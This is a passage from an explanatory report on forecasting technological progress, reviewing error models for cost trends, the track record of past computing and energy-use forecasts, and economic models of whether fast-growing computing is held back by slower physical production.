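The test favored the experience curve because the researchers supplied it with actual later production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Lafond and colleagues did the same in their test on 51 technologies, and the experience curve still beat exponential decline only slightly.

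### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n(t). The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how volatile the technology is. A shock shifts all later costs, so the forecast starts from the latest cost instead of from a trend line through all the data.

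If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ (tau) years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which adds to the forecast error every year. For a ten-year forecast based on 33 yearly changes, the terms are 10 and 3, so most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. With only five yearly changes, they are 10 and 20, so most of it comes from the estimate of the drift.

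Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make almost 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that shocks partly persist, so a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. After they allowed for this and for each technology's volatility, a single error distribution fitted all the technologies well. Longer records also improved the forecasts, which suggests that rates of improvement are fairly stable.

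The table applies their formula, including the allowance for persistent shocks, to two computing technologies and one energy technology. It shows what $1,000 worth of each technology is forecast to cost ten years later.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | $7 | $0.70 to $64 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | $11 | $0.30 to $400 |
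| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | $368 | $88 to $1,530 |

The forecasts for computing are much less precise than those for solar modules. The top of the range is about 90 times the bottom for transistors and 17 times for solar modules. In the data, technologies that improve faster are generally also more volatile. But the direction of change is more certain for computing. Even at the pessimistic end of the range, transistors get 94% cheaper, whereas solar modules have about an 8% chance of costing more after ten years.

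A forecaster can be very unsure how far two technologies' costs will fall and still be confident about which will fall faster. If shocks to the costs of transistors and solar modules are independent, for example, the formula gives about a 0.2% chance that solar modules get cheaper faster than transistors over ten years.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) added similar error ranges to the experience curve and applied the curve to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). In tests on past data, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record is short and volatile. The ranges are wide even for solar. If deployment is fast, the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is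 $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

Simple formulas can still underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with exponential and experience-curve forecasts for six energy technologies. Both approaches tended to predict slower cost declines than occurred. Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias in the opposite direction at horizons beyond 11 years, though they had few forecasts that long. These results don't justify correcting every forecast in the same direction.

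These tests mostly cover technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 with no clear fall in cost, including crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and that fossil fuels cost about as much now as they did 140 years ago. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells both appeared in the late 1950s, but solar modules then became more than 2,000 times cheaper while nuclear electricity became more expensive. The methods are good at extrapolating an established improvement, but they can't identify which new technologies will improve.

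### Why quantities are harder to forecast

Cost forecasts only partly answer whether computing or physical production will grow faster, because the question is about quantities. Even with a perfect forecast of solar module prices, we wouldn't know how many modules people will buy. Way and colleagues assume how much will be deployed instead of predicting it. They forecast costs along three paths, in which the world stops using fossil fuels by about 2050, stops by about 2070, or keeps relying on them.

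Farmer and Lafond say their methods can be applied to production, but that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. They extended past growth rates to show that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar's share in 2025 was at most about 4%.

Production also tends to be more volatile than cost. In the data Lafond and colleagues used, yearly production growth varied more than yearly cost changes for about 36 of the 51 technologies. For wind turbines, the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 57 percentage points for production and 5 for cost. Production of transistors, memory chips and hard disks, however, grew more steadily than their costs fell. Quantities may therefore be harder to forecast for energy and materials than for computing.

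Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of quantity forecasts in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*. They used data up to 2015 to forecast the shares of world electricity that onshore wind and solar would supply in 2023.

| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic | 5% | 1.5% |
| Their own model, PROLONG | 7.8% | 4.8% |
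| Actual share in 2023 | 7% | 5.3% |

After eight years, the exponential forecast for solar was more than twice the actual share and the logistic forecast was less than a third of it, so the choice of curve changed the forecast by a factor of eight.

PROLONG uses the fact that countries adopt technologies at different times. In many countries, growth speeds up, settles into a fairly steady pace and then speeds up again when policy changes, which a single logistic curve cannot reproduce. PROLONG trains a machine-learning model on 13,000 simulated worlds, each with 150 countries, to predict global growth from the early records of individual countries. It estimates the fastest yearly increase, which is k × L ÷ 4 on a logistic curve, rather than estimating the ceiling, L, directly. Estimates of the fastest increase stay fairly stable as new data arrive, but estimates of L don't.

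The good result in the table is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers chose the version of PROLONG for each technology partly by how well it reproduced the past. PROLONG's latest solar forecast already looks low. The model was fitted to data up to 2023, and its central projection is that solar will supply 12.3% of world electricity in 2030, with a 5% chance of more than about 18%. Solar's share rose from about 7% in 2024 to 8.7% in 2025. If it keeps gaining about 1.7 percentage points a year, it will reach about 17% in 2030, near the top of the forecast range.

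A similar model would be hard to build for AI chips. A few companies buy most of them in a single world market, so there is no group of early adopters to forecast later adoption from.

### When the cause of a trend changes

A fitted curve describes the result of many causes without identifying them. It gives no warning when one of them stops.

The transistor data behind the ten-year forecast end in the mid-2000s, about when lower voltages stopped making chips faster and more efficient. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, CPU performance per dollar rose about eightfold between 2005 and 2015, while even the pessimistic end of the forecast implied a 16-fold improvement. The two measures differ, since a processor's performance depends on more than the price of its transistors. Still, an engineer who understood the voltage problem would have had good reason to expect slower progress than the trend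 implied.

Farmer and Lafond reply that breaks like this occur in their data too, so the measured errors already include their effects, and that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a fair defence of the method for a technology picked at random, but a weaker one when a forecaster already knows that an important cause is about to change.

Data from before a change can make a forecast worse. Jakhmola and colleagues discard the years before a technology "takes off". They date takeoff to 1999 for onshore wind worldwide and 2010 for solar. Earlier growth was erratic and depended on experiments and niche uses, so it was a poor guide to later growth.

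Extrapolating past growth in either computing or physical production assumes that the conditions behind that growth will continue. The long record of energy and materials output comes from economies in which people ran the machines. If robots could do that work, the record would no longer show how fast output can grow. The record of AI chips since 2022 covers a period when companies were moving huge sums into a new use, which they can do only for a limited time.

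The AI record is also very short. If a ten-year forecast is based on only three yearly changes, the error formula gives 10 for future shocks and 33 for the uncertain trend. Over three-quarters of the expected squared error would then come from not knowing the underlying growth rate, even if the causes of growth stayed the same.

Forecasting the parts of a trend separately can show which one is least likely to continue. For new computing capacity, the parts are spending and performance per dollar. The tests on costs give some support for extending the trend in performance per dollar, with a wide margin of error, but none for extending the 70% yearly growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies. Ten years of that growth would increase their spending 200-fold, from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, comparable to the output of the world economy today.

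## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Analysts have been extrapolating trends in computing and energy for decades, and many of their target dates have now passed. In most cases, we can find the step in the calculation that went wrong.

### Half of the American grid

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints it with the first replies. Huber and Mills counted digital devices and multiplied by the electricity each one used, including 1,000 watts for a PC and its peripherals. They added servers, routers and chip factories, and concluded that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all digital equipment 13%. They projected that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity "within the next decade", or by about 2009. Later accounts often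 change the date to 2020, as *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) does.

The article doesn't explain how digital equipment's share of electricity use would rise from 13% to 50%. If total electricity use grew 3% a year, the equipment's use would have to grow about 18% a year.

The starting figure was also far too high. Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and elsewhere replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) reports that measured data cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of eight. All office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of American electricity, according to the same paper. Koomey also pointed out that electricity sales had grown more slowly since 1995, when internet use took off, than in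 the decade before.

Starting from 3%, even Huber and Mills's growth rate would have produced a share of only about 12% by 2009. The actual share was lower. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) reports that American data centres used almost 2% of the country's electricity in 2008. A 2002 study by the research organisation RAND, summarised in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, had projected under 5% for office and communications equipment. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) estimates that even in 2024, computing used only about 6% of the world's electricity.

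In a later article on the Manhattan Institute's website, Huber and Mills wrote that subsequent research had confirmed their conclusions. Lovins blames claims like theirs for hundreds of unneeded power plants, although cheap gas and newly deregulated markets also encouraged construction.

### Servers that companies didn't buy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Congress a much more careful projection in 2007. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated the number of servers in the country and the electricity each used, then added storage, networking and cooling. It found that data centres had used about 61 terawatt-hours in 2006, more than double the 2000 figure, and projected that they would use nearly 100 terawatt-hours in 2011 if trends continued.

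That projection implied a little less than a doubling between 2005 and 2010. The actual increase was about 36%, according to Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*. He calculated that American use would have grown 93% if the number of servers had matched market researchers' 2007 forecast. Using the actual number and a small allowance for better cooling reduced his estimate to 53%. Assuming that each server's electricity use had also stopped rising reduced it to about 20%. The 36% figure is the midpoint of these last two estimates.

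The largest error was therefore in the number of servers. Companies bought fewer than forecast after the 2008 financial crisis, and they increasingly used virtualization, software that lets one server do the work of several. Server shipments grew 15% a year in 2000–2005, then 5% a year until 2010 and 3% a year after that, according to Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*.

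The next forecast was too low. In 2016 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres had used 70 terawatt-hours in 2014, and projected that they would use 73 in 2020 if current trends continued. Researchers at the laboratory later estimated that consumption had reached 178 terawatt-hours in 2023. Even without the 40 terawatt-hours used by AI servers, this was almost twice the projection for 2020.

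### Data traffic and Bitcoin

A 2015 paper by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, then at the technology company Huawei, projected that the world's data centres would use about 3,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, and nearly 8,000 in the worst case. They multiplied forecast data traffic by the energy needed per unit of traffic. Kamiya and Coroamă object that data centres' electricity use depends mainly on computation and storage, which are only weakly related to traffic. Eric Masanet, who worked on the EPA report, makes a similar point about networks in an article from UC Santa Barbara, comparing them to a train that doesn't need twice the energy to carry twice the passengers.

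The starting figure was again too high. Andrae and Edler's central estimate for 2015 was 397 terawatt-hours, but Andrae later estimated 220 for that year. By 2020 he had cut his central projection for 2030 to 974 terawatt-hours, close to what the IEA now expects. Newspapers kept using the old numbers, including in claims that overstated the climate impact of video streaming about a hundredfold.

The Bitcoin forecasts used an even simpler method, extrapolating recent growth. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose "miners" compete for new coins by running computers. In December 2017 the journalist Eric Holthaus wrote in the magazine Grist that, at its current growth, the network would use as much electricity as the whole world by February 2020. That required growth of nearly 30% a month. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, describes similar extrapolations from the same year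 and attributes their failure to market saturation, technological limits and efficiency gains. IEA 4E, an international programme on efficient equipment, estimates that all cryptocurrency mining used around 110 terawatt-hours in 2022, only 0.4% of world electricity. This is still about as much as the Netherlands uses, so milder warnings that mining would use as much electricity as whole countries came true.

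Checking miners' income would have exposed the problem. At the time, the network issued 12.5 coins about every ten minutes, or 657,000 a year. Miners can't keep spending more on electricity than their coins are worth. At $10,000 a coin and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, new coins could pay for at most 131 terawatt-hours a year. For miners to buy the world's electricity, each coin would have had to sell for about $1.7 million.

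### A warning that has not come due

In 2020 the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a chip-industry research consortium, warned that computing could soon run short of energy. *The need for energy-efficient computing* (Natelson, 2022) summarises the argument that if demand for computing kept growing at its current rate, computing hardware would use around 10% of the world's energy by the early 2030s, or roughly 40% of its electricity.

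Computing's electricity use would have to grow about 30% a year to rise from 6% of world electricity in 2024 to 40% in 2032. Data centres' use grew 17% in 2025, and use by phones, PCs and networks presumably grew more slowly. The projected share therefore looks much too high, but the warning was conditional. Natelson expected that either computing growth would slow drastically or engineers would find much more efficient methods, and any share below 40% is consistent with one of these.

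### Why electricity use barely rose from 2010 to 2018

The overestimates of the 2010s arose mainly because efficiency rose almost as fast as demand for a long period. Masanet and four colleagues measured this in *Science* in 2020, and one of them, Koomey, describes the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) rose to 6.5 times its initial level, while data centres' electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. Electricity per instance therefore fell by a factor of six, or about 20% a year.

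The number of physical servers rose 30%, so each server ran about five times as many instances. Meanwhile power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by what its computing equipment uses, fell 25%. These figures imply the third factor in the following product:

electricity use = servers × overhead × equipment electricity per server

1.06 = 1.30 × 0.75 × 1.09

Computing equipment, including storage and networking, used about 9% more electricity per server, so almost all the savings came from doing more work on each server and using less electricity for cooling and other overheads.

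The fivefold increase in instances per server came from better hardware and fuller use of servers. The electricity a server needed per computation fell by a factor of four, a kind of gain that chipmakers can repeat with each generation, though more slowly than before 2000. Many servers had also been idle most of the time, and Koomey cites anecdotal evidence that 10% to 30% of servers in many data centres did no useful work. The gains from fuller use are limited, because operators can switch off an idle server only once and no server can be more than fully busy.

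Overheads have a similar limit, because PUE can't fall below 1. Bashir, Irwin and colleagues, in *Sustainable Computing*, give an average PUE of about 1.57 for the industry and about 1.1 for Google. Bringing an average site to Google's level would save 30% of its electricity, but eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 9%. They also call the move from small company data centres to huge cloud facilities a one-time event. By one estimate they cite, the older facilities still accounted for nearly 20% of data centres' energy use, which leaves some room for further savings. All these savings last, but they can't offset the next round of growth.

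Masanet's team wrote that existing potential for efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of demand, but did not promise that the offset would last beyond that. Instances had been doubling about every three years, so the next doubling would have ended around 2021.

Some researchers dispute the estimate. Ralph Hintemann and Simon Hinterholzer of Germany's Borderstep Institute estimate that data centres worldwide used 310 to 330 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018, at least 50% above Masanet's figure. They scaled up from detailed German data, whereas Masanet's team used worldwide equipment shipments. Bashir and colleagues call the 6% increase the most optimistic of several estimates, and note that even by this estimate, demand grew faster than efficiency.

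The finding of slow growth has some independent support. Researchers at the telecommunications companies Ericsson and Telia estimated electricity use at 220 terawatt-hours in 2015 and 223 in 2020, based on operators' reported figures. The level of use remains uncertain. The growth of computing is also uncertain, because the number of operations per instance can vary. A virtual machine of 2018 could probably do more than one of 2010, in which case efficiency improved more than sixfold.

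### Power stations and solar panels

Forecasters have overestimated physical output too. In the early 1970s, American utilities expected electricity demand to keep doubling about every ten years, but the energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend. A public power agency in Washington State began five nuclear plants on the basis of such a forecast and finished only one. Some customers in the region are still paying for the others, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency forecast in 1973–74 that worldwide nuclear capacity would reach 3,600 to 5,000 gigawatts by 2000, but it reached only about 350.

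Solar forecasts have been both too high and too low. Farmer and Lafond's trend, which had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy in 2027, is proving too high. If generation had kept doubling every two years, it would have risen from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to about 16,400 in 2027. That would be roughly 20% of world energy if each unit of solar electricity is counted as the fuel a power station would have burned to produce it.

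Solar growth has slowed since 2015. If solar generation grows 30% in both 2026 and 2027, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 4,700 terawatt-hours in 2027. Solar's share of world energy will be 6% to 7% on the fuel measure and about 3% if the electricity is counted directly, so the forecast will be three to seven times too high. The error is smaller when measured in years, since at 30% annual growth solar would reach 20% in about 2032 on the fuel measure and 2035 on the direct one.

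Official outlooks erred by much more in the other direction, underestimating growth. In 2009 the IEA projected that solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. The Economist reported in 2024 that the world had passed that level by 2016 and had 1,419 gigawatts in 2023. In 2025 alone, builders added more than twice the total capacity the IEA had projected for 2030. Farmer and Lafond compared their trend with an IEA scenario for rapid growth in renewables, in which solar would supply 16% of world electricity in 2050. If solar keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach that share around 2030.

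Pessimism about costs explains part of this. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs fell 15% a year. The IEA can reply that its scenarios show the effects of particular policies and are not predictions, but governments and investors have often read them as predictions.

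### Do the errors share a direction?

| Forecast | Method | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear capacity in 2000 (made 1973–74) | Expected rapid construction | 10 to 14 |
| Digital share of American electricity in 2009 (1999) | Device count, then assumed growth | 10 or more |
| American data-centre electricity in 2010 (2007) | Server forecast | 1.4 |
| Solar capacity in 2030 (2009) | Policy scenario | Below 0.2 by 2023 |
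| World data-centre electricity in 2020 (2015) | Traffic trend | 1.5 to 5 |
| Bitcoin electricity in 2020 (2017) | Recent growth rate | About 200 |
| Solar share of energy in 2027 (2015) | Long-run growth rate | 3 to 7, if growth stays at 30% |

(The outcome for data centres in 2020 is the estimate based on operators' reports. The Bitcoin outcome uses mining's electricity use in 2022.)

Most of these forecasts were too high, but they are a biased sample because people remember famous failures, such as the claim that computers would use half the grid's electricity, better than projections that were nearly right. Whether a forecast was too high or too low depended more on its method than on whether it covered computing or energy. Forecasts that extended a recent burst of growth were usually too high, while those that assumed a fast-growing technology would soon slow down were too low.

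For estimating data-centre energy use, counting equipment has worked better than extrapolating from traffic or growth rates. Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed more than 100 publications on the subject and graded their quality. The lowest-graded studies gave 480 to 2,000 terawatt-hours for 2023, and the highest-graded gave 210 to 440. Their own estimate is 300 to 380, based partly on data from 60 large operators. The comparison is slightly circular because the same two people graded the studies and made the estimate. Equipment counts also can't predict a sudden change in what companies buy, which is why the American forecast of 2007 was too high and the 2016 forecast was too low.

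Some forecasts made during the AI boom have again started from wrong figures. In 2023 the consultancy BCG estimated that American data centres had used 126 terawatt-hours in 2022. A year later it put their 2024 use at 325 terawatt-hours, when the actual figure was about 180, and more than doubled its projection for 2030. The IEA's forecasts have been more accurate so far. In early 2024 it projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would together use 620 to 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026. If data centres' use grows another 17% this year and mining still uses about 110 terawatt-hours, the total will be around 680, near the bottom of that range.

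### Has AI proved the early warnings right?

Data centres' electricity use started rising quickly well before the AI boom. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that it grew by 50% to 80% between 2018 and 2023. AI probably accounted for only about a third of the increase. The combined use of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's data centres more than tripled over the same period. Demand for cloud services kept growing while the easy energy savings ran out.

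Since 2023, AI has made computing grow much faster. From 2010 to 2018, the number of compute instances grew about 26% a year and efficiency improved about 25% a year, offsetting nearly all of the growth. AI computing capacity now grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, repeating the entire sixfold efficiency gain of 2010–2018 would offset only about two years of growth. New AI data centres also start with efficient cooling and heavily used chips, so they have less waste to remove.

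*Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (2025), by the co-author of the 1999 article, argues that efficiency makes data centres use more power because people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper. The history of lighting supports this mechanism, but Mills's old forecast was still wrong. It started from a number four times too high and predicted a surge in demand from PCs and the internet that never came. The forecast was that computing would use half of America's electricity by 2009, but data centres used only 4.4% in 2023.

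The view of Lovins, his old opponent, has held up better at the world scale. In May 2025 Lovins wrote that data centres had accounted for only about 5% of the growth in world electricity use in 2024, and he expected their share of growth to be 5% to 10% through 2030. The IEA's figures for 2025 imply about 8%.

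## Does slow physical growth hold back an economy with fast-growing computing?

Most production needs both computing and physical inputs. A delivery company with more computing can plan better routes, but it still needs vans and fuel. If better planning can replace enough vans and fuel, fast growth in computing can speed up growth across the whole economy. If it can't, the supply of vans and fuel limits how fast output can grow, and each extra computer is worth less than the last.

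### How easily can computing replace physical inputs?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical inputs, and firms respond by using 0.5% more computing per unit of physical inputs. The elasticity is then 0.5. The standard production function with a constant elasticity is

Y = (a × C^ρ + b × P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

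Y is output, C is computing capacity in use, P is physical inputs and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. The weights a and b add up to one. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and with equal weights the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

If C and P both start at 1, output is 1. With P unchanged, ten times as much computing raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. More computing shrinks the term 0.5/C towards zero, so output can never exceed 2P.

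The table shows output for three elasticities if computing grows 2.5-fold a year and physical inputs grow 3% a year.

| Year | Computing | Physical inputs | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.03 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.06 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 98 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 11 | 30 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 1.34 | 2.7 | 113 | 2,441 |

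With an elasticity of 0.5, output growth falls from 46% in the first year to 3%, the growth rate of physical inputs, in the tenth. With an elasticity of 2, output growth approaches that of computing, and computing alone can then sustain growth. With an elasticity of exactly one, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = C^a × P^b, and output grows 60% every year.

These growth rates are unrealistic because equal weights give computing half of all income at the start. If its share were 2% and the elasticity were 0.5, the ceiling would be 1.02P, so unlimited computing would raise output by only 2%. The ceiling also depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.9, it is 512P. With an elasticity below one, output therefore has a limit, but that limit may be far above current output.

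The elasticity also affects the gap between the two growth rates. If firms keep their costs as low as possible, then

growth rate of C − growth rate of P = σ × rate at which computing gets relatively cheaper

Suppose performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, as it has for AI chips, while physical inputs grow 3% a year and their prices stay level. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and physical inputs is 0.5, computing in use grows 26% a year and doubles every three years. With an elasticity of 1, it grows 53% a year and doubles every 19 months. With an elasticity of 2, it grows 2.3-fold a year and doubles every ten months. The gap is narrower when the two are harder to substitute, but computing still grows faster than physical inputs as long as it keeps getting cheaper.

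By the same formula, the recent 2.5-fold growth in AI computing would require an elasticity of about 2.2. The lasting value is probably lower, because companies are building ahead of demand and finding new uses for AI, which would appear in the formula as a change in the weights.

### Signs that information is displacing other inputs

When computing gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. Nordhaus (2017) used this relationship in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* to test whether information technology was coming to dominate the American economy. He defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year.

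Nordhaus distinguished between what consumers buy and how firms produce. If consumers spend a growing share of their income on information goods, total consumption growth rises towards the growth rate of those goods, but no higher. Production, however, can accelerate without limit, because information capital (such as computers and software) is also a product. When it accounts for nearly all income, output is proportional to it. More output then pays for more information capital, which also becomes more productive every year. If its productivity rises 10% a year, the economy's growth rate itself eventually doubles about every seven years.

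In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant workforce, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, although workers' share of income falls towards zero.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has newer data on 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. The table compares his results with the lab's July 2026 update.

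| Expected if information displaces other inputs | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper fastest | No, the share fell slightly | Not tracked |
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Unclear, close to one | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Yes, the old trend continues |
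| Capital grows faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information's share of capital rises | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Productivity jumps in industries that use computers, if official data understate how much computers improve | No | Not tracked |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share has risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The version published in 2021 added tests of capital prices and wages, which also came out negative, according to a summary in the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*.

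These tests are less informative about physical bottlenecks than about labour, because Nordhaus's model combines all inputs other than information capital into "labour" and so can't distinguish a shortage of workers from a shortage of copper. His estimates for particular kinds of equipment are more useful here. They compare changes in each kind's price with changes in its share of all capital. For information-processing equipment as a whole, the elasticity was 1.57 between 1929 and 2015. For computers it was only 0.60 between 2000 and 2015, while for software it was 1.25. Before the AI boom, then, companies bought more computers as prices fell, but not enough to keep computers' share of capital from falling.

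Extending slow trends for a century also assumes that nothing sudden will happen, which is the point in dispute. The newer data show some change but no break from past trends. The Stanford lab rates six of its indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before the AI boom, and the lab compares them with their 2010 levels, so the continuation of an old trend can count as strong evidence. On the physical side, energy use is growing at close to its average rate, and electricity generation is growing slightly faster than its average.

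The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital against output because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. Companies may first install a lot of equipment that produces little, which would raise the ratio, but if machines later run the economy, each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower it.

Productivity is more controversial. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, argued in February that an AI-driven productivity take-off had begun. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* replies that output growth rose to about 5% a year in the late-1990s boom, whereas recent gains look more like those after the 2008 financial crisis, when firms cut labour faster than output fell. The lab's July update supports the sceptics so far.

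Technology companies are investing as if computing's share of spending will rise. The five largest American ones spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match the investment. The companies' plans are evidence of what managers expect, but they don't establish whether customers will pay.

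An elasticity that is low today may also change as machines learn more tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which tasks complement one another but machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task. Production generates data, and data make machines better at tasks that people still do. If the economy also reinvests in capital, growth eventually explodes even when the tasks are strong complements. This weakens the case that scarce labour will always hold growth back. The model doesn't settle whether scarce energy or metal will, because its single kind of capital can do any task and can expand through investment.

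### Hardware and software

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, divide the economy into physical action and instructions. "Hardware" performs the action and includes human muscle, machines and computers. "Software" provides the instructions and includes human thought as well as computer programs. In simplified form,

Y = F(K + L, H + Ψ)

Physical capital (K) and human physical labour (L) can replace each other as hardware, and human cognitive work (H) and digital software (Ψ, psi) can replace each other as software. But hardware and software complement each other, so a bakery with no oven can't make up for it with a better recipe.

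Companies can copy a program at almost no cost, so the amount of software in use grows with the computing capacity available to run it. Under full automation, programs can do all cognitive work, so investment in machines and computers expands both hardware and software, and output grows in proportion to the capital stock, K. Under partial automation, some essential tasks still need people. More computers can't make up for the shortage of human work, so long-run growth depends on technology that makes people more productive at those tasks.

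Growiec and Prettner (2026) estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that full automation could raise economic growth towards 20% to 30% a year, the rate at which they say general-purpose computing has historically grown. If people remain essential to production, they assume growth of 1.75% a year. Output doubles about every three years at 25% growth and about every 40 years at 1.75%.

Neither paper shows that physical production could keep up. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka treat energy and raw materials as free and unlimited, and leave a more realistic treatment to later research. Growiec and Prettner assume there is enough energy and supporting equipment. Both papers also count chips and robots in the same stock of capital. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year while the number of robots, trucks and furnaces grows 3% a year, the economy gets far more instructions but hardly more capacity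 to carry them out. Output then hits the same kind of ceiling as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5.

In this model, full automation produces rapid growth only if robots and factories grow about as fast as computers. The gap between their growth rates closes mainly because physical production speeds up. Under partial automation, physical output grows at close to its historical pace, and computing can keep growing faster while its price falls. The historical evidence fits partial automation. The three economists found that software, which they define broadly, grew faster than hardware in the United States between 1968 and 2019. If the two are complements, hardware was becoming the scarcer input.

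### Automating cognitive work before physical work

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or grasping a cup, can require far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as algebra. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), computers can do all cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92 years.

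The calculation divides the computing needed by the computing available. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. Each kind of work takes a billion hours a year. The world starts with 10²² operations a year, and this grows at a continuous rate of 0.2, or 22% a year. Then

years until cognitive automation = ln(10²³ ÷ 10²²) ÷ 0.2 = 11.5

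years until physical automation = ln(10³⁰ ÷ 10²²) ÷ 0.2 = 92

The example starts with about 32 million times too little computing, because it uses 10²² operations per year as world AI capacity. Bara's introduction correctly gives about 10²² per second. The example's billion hours of work is also too low, since 500,000 people could do that in a year and the world has about 3.5 billion workers. AI computing has been growing 2.5-fold a year, not by 22% as the example assumes.

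The table corrects these assumptions one at a time. Each row keeps the corrections above it.

| Assumption changed | Cognitive work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Operations per second converted to operations per year | Already automated | 6 years |
| 3.5 billion workers | Already automated | 50 years |
| Computing grows 2.5-fold a year | Already automated | 11 years |
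| Cognitive work takes 10¹⁵ operations per second | 5 years | 11 years |

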